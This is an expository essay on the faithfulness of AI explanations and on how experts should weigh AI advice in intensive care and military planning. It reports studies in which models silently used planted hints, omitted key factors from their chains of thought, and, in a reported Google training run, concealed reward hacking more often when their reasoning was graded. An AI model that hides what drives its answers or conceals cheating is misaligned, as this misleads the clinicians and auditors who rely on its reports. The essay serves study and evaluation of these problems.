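The engineer first needs to know which gaps could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

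For the top two rows this is about 0.06, or three runs in 50, so a gap of up to six runs means little. The crackles were a backup to the man's oxygen need. Removing them seems to do nothing at first, but once his oxygen need is steady, removing them lowers the count from 31 to 14. An engineer who ran only the first test would call them an unused fact. The booking is the serious problem, because the explanation leaves it out even though it has about as much effect as both cues together.

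The counts can't rule out other missing factors that nobody tested, and they concern only one patient. They also show what the output responds to, but not how the system works inside. Altering a record may make it suggest a different illness. For example, a man whose oxygen need has tripled but whose chest is clear might have a clot in his lungs, so the advice could change because of that new suspicion. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany bad advice.

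Testing every fact by hand is slow. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had a second language model list the facts in each question and write versions without them. They collected 50 answers to each version, then compared each fact's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it. For a deleted fact, the effect is:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_y P(y \mid \text{fact removed}) \, \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{fact removed})}{P(y \mid \text{original})}$$

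Here y runs over the possible answers, and the effect is 0 if removing the fact changes nothing. One exam question asks how to treat a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave these results:

| Fact | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
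| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The explanations never mentioned the fact with the largest effect. Across 30 medical questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and its citation in the explanations was 0.30 for this model and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5, with wide margins of error.

An engineer can also plant a factor in the AI's input, so that she knows what the explanation should mention. Afolabi and colleagues added hints such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 exam questions. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

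In a hospital, the planted hint could be a note that the night registrar thinks the man needs more fluid. The AI may be right to give that opinion some weight, but if its explanation doesn't mention the note, the doctor may think the AI and the registrar reached the same view independently.

### Predicting the advice on altered cases

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the system would recommend for a slightly different patient. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed a test of this. A designer could show doctors the man's record and the AI's advice, then show them an altered record and ask what the system would recommend. Half of the doctors would also see the explanation. The designer would then run the system on the altered record and count the correct predictions in each group.

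Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large version of the test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease. Five other AI models made the predictions. The researchers scored the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

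The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is probably the best evidence that written explanations contain information about the model that wrote them. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the rate was about 7% for the leading models.

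People gained much less in a smaller study of GPT-4, an older model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the same formula, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not affect GPT-4's answer.

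It also matters when the model writes its reasons. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how accurately an AI could predict three small models' answers. Its accuracy rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it saw reasoning the models wrote before answering, but by only 3 to 4 points when it saw justifications they wrote afterwards. Much of the benefit from the earlier reasoning wasn't specific to the model that wrote it, however. One model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other models' answers, presumably because it contained useful information about the question.

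Doctors could cause the same confusion, because they can often predict sensible advice from their own knowledge of medicine, so a designer needs some cases in which the system behaves oddly. Mayne and colleagues took their pairs from real data instead of inventing changes. A hospital could similarly search for past patients who match on every cited cue but would receive opposite advice. If one has a scan booking and the other doesn't, the hospital has found a factor missing from the explanation without having to guess it.

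### Making an expectancy fail

The explanation may also predict that the man's need for oxygen will stop rising by 23:00. To test whether this prediction is connected to the system's reading of him, the engineer can write two continuations of his record that differ only in how much oxygen he needs at 23:00, 5 litres in one and 8 litres in the other. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the rise to 8 should lower belief in the reading from 0.8 to about a third. The system should then at least suggest another explanation for his breathing, or recommend the checks that came with the prediction.

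If the AI keeps the same reading with the same confidence in both cases, and only writes a new justification for the second, the expectancy played no part in its reasoning. The engineer should compare the readings as well as the actions, because stopping the fluids may still be right if the infection is inflaming the patient's lungs. She also needs a continuation in which something unrelated happens, such as a rash, to catch a system that drops its reading whenever anything goes wrong.

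In half of the runs, she should hide the 22:00 explanation from the model. A language model that can see its own failed prediction may revise its reading because of that text. This would be useful at the bedside, but it wouldn't show that the expectation came from the original reading. The studies above all used one-off questions, so they don't show how often current systems would pass this test.

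### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write a long chain of thought before they answer, then a shorter explanation for the user. The chain of thought can influence the recommendation because it comes first, while a justification written afterward cannot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned them in the chain of thought. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), when the models used a hint, they revealed it only about 1% to 20% of the time.

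*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is more encouraging about the chain of thought, though not about the final answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 models with publicly available weights:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both the chain of thought and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
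| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A doctor who sees only the answer would learn about the hint a third of the time, while an auditor who could read both the answer and the chain of thought would find it in 88% of cases. This difference is a good reason for a hospital to demand access to the chain of thought when it buys a system. The two studies used different models and hints, and their rates differ so much that neither is a reliable estimate for another system.

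Some omissions may occur only because no text can include everything that influenced an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by sampling each model's reasoning many times. For one type of hint, a small model's score for faithful reasoning rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts. Two other models stayed below 0.5, and extra attempts hardly helped with two other types of hint. Whatever its cause, an omission still misleads the doctor, because she reads only one explanation and doesn't collect reasons from many runs as an engineer can.

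*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning can leave out key factors even when the problem is too hard to solve without reasoning in text.

Training can also make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for the model. Google also analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of its cheating that the model kept quiet about rose from 11.2%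 to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

A hospital could easily cause the same problem. Doctors would give low marks to an explanation that cites a scan booking. If the developer trains the system on those marks, the bookings may disappear from the explanations but still determine the advice.

### Looking inside the model

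Someone with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it settled on an answer before writing out its reasoning. One method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the activity inside the network. If a probe can predict "stop the fluids" before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for a choice already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) covers decoding these early answers and steering them, which means altering the internal activity to try to change the answer. Steering is the stronger test, because a pattern that predicts the answer may not control it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses gradients to compare how much the answer depends on the written reasoning and on the original prompt. Heavy dependence on the prompt suggests that the answer bypassed the written reasoning.

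Reasoning that follows an early answer can still be genuine if it could have changed that answer. Klein's fire commanders also thought of an action first and tested it afterwards. For a model, an engineer can investigate this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

These methods don't yet work well on long recommendations. A probe works best with a short list of possible answers, such as "stop" and "continue", but the plan for the supply convoy involves dozens of choices. An AI agent that checks the river level halfway through its planning can't have made all those choices at the start. It is probably most practical to test one important choice at a time, such as where to build the bridge.

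*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also describes a study in which individual steps stopped influencing the answer 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, so the last part of a long chain of thought may be the least informative. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no research that compared a model's internal states with its stated reasoning. A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't make this comparison itself, because it doesn't have the model's weights.

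### Fit or faithfulness

Suppose the hospital must choose between two explanations of the same advice. One cites the crackles and the oxygen in terms a doctor would use, but neither finding affected the recommendation. The other is an accurate table of 40 attributions with the scan booking near the top.

An unfaithful but convincing explanation can persuade people whether or not the advice is good. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong, and they argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The objection to a faithful table is that busy doctors won't read it, so it won't prevent errors. Doctors in the 2023 prescribing trial rated a list of just five inputs at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness.

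Using a language model to turn the table into prose doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Hong and Roth's study of attributions, a fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the attributions more fluently, the gain fell to about 2 points. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the language model can write and checking its output.

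For the intensive-care system, the engineer could start with a list of factors that have passed the altered-record check. The language model would write only from that list, and a separate program would check that the text included the most influential factors and added nothing. The doctor might then read: "This advice depends mainly on his kidney-scan booking. Without it, the system would usually recommend more fluid." This explanation is faithful, fits the way she thinks and lets her reject the advice in seconds.

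The trade-off is real when the AI's reasons have no clinical name. If the advice comes from a faint pattern across 40 measurements, no short list of cues will describe that pattern accurately. It would be better to tell the doctor this and show her how often the system has been right about similar patients than to give her three familiar cues that had little to do with the advice.

### Don't human advisers rationalise too?

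Human experts also misreport their own reasoning, at least some of the time. A fire captain who left a burning house credited a sixth sense. A medical consultant who cites the crackles in a man's lungs may really have reacted to the colour of his skin. Other doctors still find her advice useful, so it may seem unfair to hold an AI to a higher standard.

Another argument for caring less about faithfulness is that experts can learn from an explanation whatever produced it. If the screen mentions crackles the doctor missed, she can listen to the man's chest and learn something true about him. She can also check at 23:00 whether an expectancy has been met. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer.

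This is a sensible way to treat individual claims, but it doesn't tell the doctor how much weight to give the recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with even odds that the man has had too much fluid, and hearing crackles makes it three times as likely as not. She believes the AI has also weighed other clinical signs, so she counts its advice as separate evidence worth another factor of four:

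$$1 \times 3 \times 4 = 12 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or about } 92\%$$

If the advice came from the scan booking and the booking is no evidence about his lungs, that factor should be 1, and the odds are only three to one, a probability of 75%. The crackles are real in both cases. A system can also mislead her with true statements alone, by citing the signs that favour stopping and omitting those that favour continuing.

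The comparison with a consultant also has limits. Colleagues know her habits, can question her and have seen her be wrong. Her rationalisations affect the patients she sees, whereas a system that relies on scan bookings will make the same mistake in every hospital that has installed it. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about the system, and that evidence is easier to get, because testers can run the system 50 times on the same patient with one fact changed, which they can't do with a consultant.

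Faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters most when the expert can't check an explanation's claims in time. A doctor can check a claim about a patient's chest by listening to it, which takes less than a minute. But a commander who reads that the enemy won't shell a bridge can't confirm this before the trucks start to cross, so she needs to know whether the system based that prediction on last night's reconnaissance or on irrelevant data.

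## When the expert cannot recognise the situation or the plan

The convoy's commander may never have taken trucks across a river within range of enemy guns. She will still have a feeling about the plan when she looks at the map, but it will rest on far less experience than a fire captain's feeling about a burning house, which comes from hundreds of earlier fires. An explanation that matches how experts recognise situations relies on them having learned to do so correctly. If they haven't, even well-chosen cues may only strengthen a bad intuition.

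### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared their views and found that they mostly agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where intuition fails and Klein had spent much of his showing where it succeeds. An expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Her environment must contain valid cues, signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to how an action turns out. She must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

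Her confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets these conditions, because a skilled intuition and a faulty one feel the same. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them, and each new case made him trust his intuition more.

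Applied to three settings, the conditions look roughly like this:

| Setting | Are there valid cues? | Does the expert find out whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Fireground | Yes. Heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together | Usually within minutes |
| Intensive-care unit | Many, though their meaning depends on the patient | Within minutes for blood pressure. Kidney damage takes days to appear and has several possible causes |
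| Months-long campaign | Some for supply and movement, very few for how an enemy government will react | Months later, and mixed up with weather, luck and other people's decisions |

Kahneman and Klein rate firefighting and medicine as fairly high in validity. They group warfare with poker, where a good move improves the odds without guaranteeing anything. They put long-term political forecasts with stock picking, where the outcome is close to unpredictable. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A campaign that lasts months involves both military judgment and political forecasting, and a commander who is good at moving an army may be no better than anyone else at predicting when the other side will negotiate.

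Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think most professionals have it. James Shanteau's review of occupations listed physicians and nurses both among the professionals who develop real expertise and among those who don't. The intensive-care doctor is probably a good judge of whether the last bag of fluid worked, because she has watched blood pressure respond to fluid many times. She is probably a worse judge of what another litre tonight will do to the man's kidneys next week, when he may be on another ward. An explanation can rely on her recognition for the first judgment, but for the second, seeing how similar patients fared would help her more, with a warning that their doctors chose the treatments.

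Most of the field evidence concerns decisions that people made in minutes or less. The fire commanders usually took less than a minute. None of this research followed a commander through a campaign, so using it to design explanations for a campaign commander is an extrapolation.

### Where recognition gave way

One fire in the fireground study, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain, while none of the others took longer than 12 hours. Klein and colleagues did not consider the local firefighters experts in this kind of fire. Several departments had to work together, nobody was clearly in command at first, and the officers eventually called in consultants.

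| How the officers reached the decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Deliberated between options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Constructed a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

(The study's text says the officers deliberated over roughly 59% of the pumping-station decisions. Its tables give 8 out of 22, and those are the figures used here.)

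Nine of the 22 decisions at the pumping station took more than five minutes, and none of the other 134 did. Unfamiliarity may explain the difference, but so may group discussion and lower time pressure. The officers made most of the 22 decisions in groups, and Klein and colleagues suspect that the deliberation had more to do with group discussion than with how any one person was thinking. The researchers put only three of the 22 decisions in their top two levels of time pressure, compared with 92 of the other 134. It seems more surprising that recognition still accounted for nearly half the decisions at a fire unlike any the officers had seen.

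A later study is more informative because the same people made both familiar and less familiar decisions. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) studied 17 commanders managing forest fires that burned for a month, and examined 110 decisions in total. Half of the commanders had at least 24 years' experience. Two observers lived with the teams for eight days, and one interviewed the commanders again months later.

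The researchers classed 79 of these as functional, meaning they fell within the commander's own job, such as where to place a line to stop the fire. The other 31 were organisational. For instance, one commander had to divide a group of fires between teams, knowing that his choice would affect the fires' national priority and therefore how many scarce crews he could get.

| What the commander did | Functional decisions | Organisational decisions |
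|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 68% | 68% |
| Knew what to do without deliberating | 49% | 26% |
| Compared options side by side | 38% | 61% |
| Used recognition for both situation and action | 56% | 39% |

The differences in the two middle rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the last row could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The first row is the most useful for a designer. Commanders recognised organisational problems as often as fire problems, but they were less likely to have an action ready.

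Taynor and colleagues think this is because the commanders had risen through the ranks by fighting fires and had less experience of running organisations. Kahneman and Klein's second condition suggests another reason. A commander finds out that a line is in the wrong place when the fire crosses it, but may never learn that another way of dividing the fires would have worked better. Both explanations could be right, and the study can't separate them.

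A commander could switch between recognition and comparison in a single afternoon. One commander had 80 firefighters on a steep slope when he heard there was smoke below them, and he ordered them down to a creek. When he saw them looking around anxiously at the fire, he didn't have to think before setting them to clear brush. Then he spent several minutes deciding whether they should stay there. The cliff above the creek had nothing on it to burn, which protected one side, but burning logs could roll off the top. He moved everyone downstream and later compared two routes back to camp.

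An AI system advising this man would need to change the form of its explanations as his decisions changed. A cue such as "smoke below you" would be enough to send him to the creek. To choose a route back to camp, he would want to see the two options side by side, with the time and effort each would take. A weighted scoring table could help someone who already understands the situation but can't choose between options, though it does little for a doctor who doubts the diagnosis behind it.

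None of these researchers observed a military staff planning a campaign. The wildland teams are the nearest equivalent, and Taynor and colleagues chose them partly as a stand-in for military command. A full team had 25 to 35 people in sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and it held two planning meetings and two briefings a day. The commanders could rarely see the fire for themselves, and recent information from another person was a driving factor in 88% of the decisions. An explanation for a planning staff should therefore state who reported each cue and when, since staff officers can't check the cues in person.

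The planning meetings also improved plans by collecting criticisms, without comparing the plans with alternatives. In Klein's more formal version, the premortem, a team imagines its plan has failed disastrously and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein both recommend it. A staff could do the same with an AI's plan, provided the explanation sets out the assumptions clearly enough for people to criticise them.

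Suppose an AI system recommends spending six weeks cutting an enemy's rail supply before attacking. No one on the staff has fought a campaign like this, so they can't judge the plan by recognition. The explanation could set tests for them to check during the six weeks. For example (the numbers are invented), traffic through the main junction should fall from 40 trains a day to below 15 within two weeks, and the enemy's guns should be firing noticeably less by the fourth week. These expectancies would give the staff some of the quick feedback that the campaign as a whole doesn't provide, but they would test only the supply part of the plan. If the plan also depends on the enemy government losing its resolve, the explanation should label that prediction as close to a guess. Attaching cues and a deadline to it would make it look like the kind of judgment people can learn to make.

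### Advice that no expert would have thought of

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. Kahneman and Klein give a puzzle that asks for one word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people solve it, but almost everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. They also say that Garry Kasparov saw patterns in chess that other grandmasters missed, but that those players could see he was right when led through the idea. When an AI recommends a plan that an expert could recognise as good but couldn't have found, the explanation has to lead her through the plan until she sees that it is good. A mental simulation can do that.

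Advice is harder to explain when it depends on a pattern that no human has learned. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal workings for chess concepts that people don't know, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

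They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the activity along a line of play that AlphaZero chose with the activity along a worse line that it had considered. They looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the chosen line the higher score:

$$v \cdot z_{\text{chosen}} > v \cdot z_{\text{worse}}$$

Here z is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at a position, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results.

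Many directions found this way would be useless to a human player, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if example positions could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it. They also checked that the concept had more in common with AlphaZero's games than with human ones. The remaining concepts seemed new and teachable, though nobody had a name for them.

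The grandmasters learned from examples. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| Grandmaster | Agreed with AlphaZero's move before | Agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, which is remarkable for people who had already spent most of their lives studying chess. But the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. All four players had the lessons, so there was no untaught group to show how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier puzzles in the later test. One lesson also failed. The final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge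 gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), concludes that such teaching is possible "at the highest human level", which is as much as these results support.

The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could raise her score by learning the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose, without understanding why they are good. This would be a serious worry in a hospital, but it isn't in chess, because AlphaZero's choices are usually better than a grandmaster's.

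Advice of this kind may become more common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. This is only one network playing one game, but if other systems are similar, an engineer who finds familiar cues inside a model may be looking at an early stage of its processing and missing what determined the advice.

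Teaching a new pattern takes far more time than explaining one recommendation. In an invented example, an AI system discovers that a certain group of patients with septic shock do better if doctors start the vasopressor after the first litre of fluid instead of the third. The group isn't in any textbook, and a doctor can't learn to recognise it in five minutes from one patient. The system can still show her that the advice depends on a pattern she won't know, how often the pattern has held up in other hospitals, and what she should expect to see within the hour if it applies to her patient.

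The hospital could teach her the following week. It might give her 12 past cases to work through, show her the AI's advice and the outcome for each, and then test her on 12 new ones. She might eventually recognise such patients herself, and explanations could then be as short as those for any familiar situation.

Medicine has no equivalent of playing out the position, though. A patient who did well on the AI's plan might have done equally well on another. If the pattern came from something like the kidney-scan booking, the course would teach the AI's mistake to every doctor in the hospital, and the lesson would appear to have worked if the test scored agreement with the AI. The hospital would need good evidence for the pattern before teaching it, preferably from a trial.

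### When the AI is more accurate than the expert

Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 80% of a hospital's most difficult cases, while the hospital's doctors alone correctly diagnose 40%. With a gap that wide, it is reasonable to ask why a doctor should judge the AI's reasoning at all.

In 100 of these cases, the AI makes 20 mistakes. Suppose a doctor spots every mistake and replaces it with a correct diagnosis 40% of the time, which is generous, since these are probably the hardest cases of all. She adds eight correct diagnoses. She would lose just as many by rejecting only 10% of the AI's correct answers:

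$$20 \times 0.4 = 8 \qquad\qquad 80 \times 0.1 = 8$$

Real doctors reject more good advice than that. The intensive-care physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. A doctor who rejected wrong and right diagnoses at those rates would get about 63 out of 100 correct, compared with 80 if she always agreed. The comparison is unfair to those physicians in one respect, because they were judging doses, and stopping a dangerous dose prevents harm even if the doctor doesn't know the right one.

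Several philosophers have defended versions of this practical case for deferring to the AI. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out their arguments before disagreeing. Alex London points out that medicine has often relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a system simply because it is reliable.

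In this last argument, a reliable system must score well on tests, and its output must also be the kind of thing that experts accept as evidence for the decision. Buijsman's example is a program that predicts criminality from faces, which would fail the second requirement however well it scored. A model that relies on scan bookings ought to fail as well, but somebody first has to discover that it relies on them. So even a hospital that intends to defer to its AI needs an engineer and a clinician to examine what the model depends on before anyone uses it.

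Buijsman's first objection is that an accurate AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer. Recruiters in another study chose worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort when the AI was better.

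These are good reasons to doubt that adding a human check improves an accurate system, but someone who favours deference could use them to argue for removing the human. Buijsman hopes explanations will help people rely on AI more sensibly. He acknowledges that the usual feature scores and counterfactuals have made little difference, and suggests they failed because they didn't give people real understanding. He may be right, but someone could use the same argument to excuse any explanation that fails. Better evidence comes from a few studies in which explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check reduced overreliance. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

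The procedural argument holds that people affected by an important decision are owed reasons for it, even if the decision is correct. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests and to challenge mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power over others have to justify how they use it, even when they use it well. The man in septic shock, or his family, might care more about avoiding dialysis than about a slightly better chance of leaving hospital early. They can't raise this if the doctor can tell them only that the computer is usually right.

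This is a strong argument for being able to explain the doctor's decision. It gives much less reason to put the explanation on her screen at 22:00, since the family can wait an hour for it. The argument also applies differently in war, where the enemy is not owed an explanation of the plan to defeat him, but the soldiers who will cross the bridge and the government that sent them may be.

Buijsman proposes changing the AI's role so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI's reasoning. He describes a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Clinicians then draw the conclusion from tests they understand. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, and either could send a woman for further tests.

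The AI could recommend that the intensive-care doctor raise the man's legs before anyone gives him more fluid. If his pressure doesn't change, she has her own reason to stop the fluids, and she can explain it to others. Similarly, the AI could advise the commander where to send a drone before the convoy sets out. Recommending a test first is a good design when a quick test can settle the question, and it avoids much of the difficulty of making the AI's reasoning understandable.

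A doctor who orders the tests the AI suggests and then weighs the results herself also gives up some of the AI's advantage. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas do well largely because they pick up weak cues and weigh them the same way every time, and that consistency is lost when the doctor does the weighing. Where the AI's record is much better than hers, it makes sense to accept its recommendation by default and use the explanation to look for something the AI couldn't have known, such as that the nurse had turned up the oxygen.

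That arrangement requires a track record, which a campaign doesn't provide. A hospital can build one for a diagnostic AI because it usually finds out eventually what was wrong with each patient. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A months-long campaign meets none of these requirements, so the commander's intuition is weakest where nobody can show that the AI's advice is any better. AlphaZero learned from millions of games under fixed rules. An AI could also fight a million simulated campaigns, but that experience would only be as good as the simulator. Without a track record, the staff have to judge the plan on its reasons.

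Deferring to the AI may also make commanders worse at judging for themselves. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry about what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own judgments, and an officer who accepts the AI's plan every time does not get that practice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also fear that commanders who use similar systems will all miss the same surprises.

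Their evidence is mostly about single decisions. They cite research in which people accepted wrong automated advice 60% to 80% of the time, which doesn't show that anyone's judgment declined over the years. But Kahneman and Klein's second condition suggests a plausible way this could happen. People learn from feedback on their own judgments, and a commander who never commits to one learns from the outcome only whether the AI was right. Junior officers would be the most affected, since they are still developing their judgment.

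Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to require written accounts of command reasoning, practice in challenging the AI, and ways of working without it. A simpler habit would be for each officer to record her own plan before seeing the AI's, as the intensive-care doctor does with a tap or two, and later compare both with what happened. She can learn from her plan without acting on it. When the AI's judgment is clearly better, acting on her own plan could get people killed, so she should practise deciding alone in exercises and on past cases.

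## Testing the explanation with experts

A hospital or headquarters can test whether an explanation helps by giving experts some past cases with the explanation and some without, then comparing how well they choose. Officers can also use these cases to practise making decisions.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to specify the decision the expert faces. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) lists what an experiment has to define: what the person doesn't know, what she can choose, what she sees, how that information relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score her choice. In the septic shock case, the doctor doesn't know whether the man has had enough fluid, and she can stop or continue giving it.

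The expert also has to know how her decisions will be scored. If one doctor thinks the goal is to save the kidneys and another thinks it is to save the lungs, a difference in results between two displays may only reflect the doctors' different goals. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way, but participants had enough information to work out the best choice in only 10 of those 39 studies.

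Scoring a decision by what happened to the patient can be unfair. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues would compare the choice with the best one possible given the forecast.

The test should use real cases, including some that the system got wrong. If every recommendation is right, the most persuasive explanation will always score best.

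Each case should appear in three conditions: without AI, with the recommendation alone, and with the recommendation and its explanation. Comparing the first condition with the other two shows whether the AI helps at all, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the explanation. A doctor shouldn't see the same case twice, so the designer can split 30 cases into three sets and the doctors into three groups, and give each group a different set in each condition.

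A placebo is worth adding as a fourth condition. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In a simulated ward, the placebo could be three true but irrelevant facts about the patient.

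The last choice is whom to test. Hoffman and colleagues accept non-experts and simplified tasks for early trials, but warn that the findings may not carry over to real work. They advise against convenient stand-in tasks such as identifying birds. The task also has to be hard enough that experts could use help, since people lose interest in an AI system they can always beat. Real work involves several people, jobs and computer systems, so a realistic test for the intensive-care doctor would include a second patient and a ringing phone. Researchers should report results for consultants and trainees separately, because the two groups may have different goals.

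Hoffman and colleagues also recommend interviewing people afterwards, with questions such as "Why do you think the AI system did that?" The answers can help a designer interpret the scores. For example, an interview might reveal that a doctor rejected a wrong recommendation because she distrusts all computers, not because of the explanation.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors must choose between stopping and continuing fluids in 100 cases, and the AI recommends the right option in 80. Because there are only two options, a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right choice.

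| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 78 | 19 | 79 |
| With a discriminating explanation | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| Always accepting | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation adds three correct decisions, which its designer might well report as a success, but the doctors would score 80 by accepting all the advice without reading it. The explanation also makes them worse at telling good advice from bad. With the recommendation alone, they accept 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong, a gap of 10 percentage points. The persuasive explanation narrows the gap to 2.5 points, and the discriminating one widens it to 42.5.

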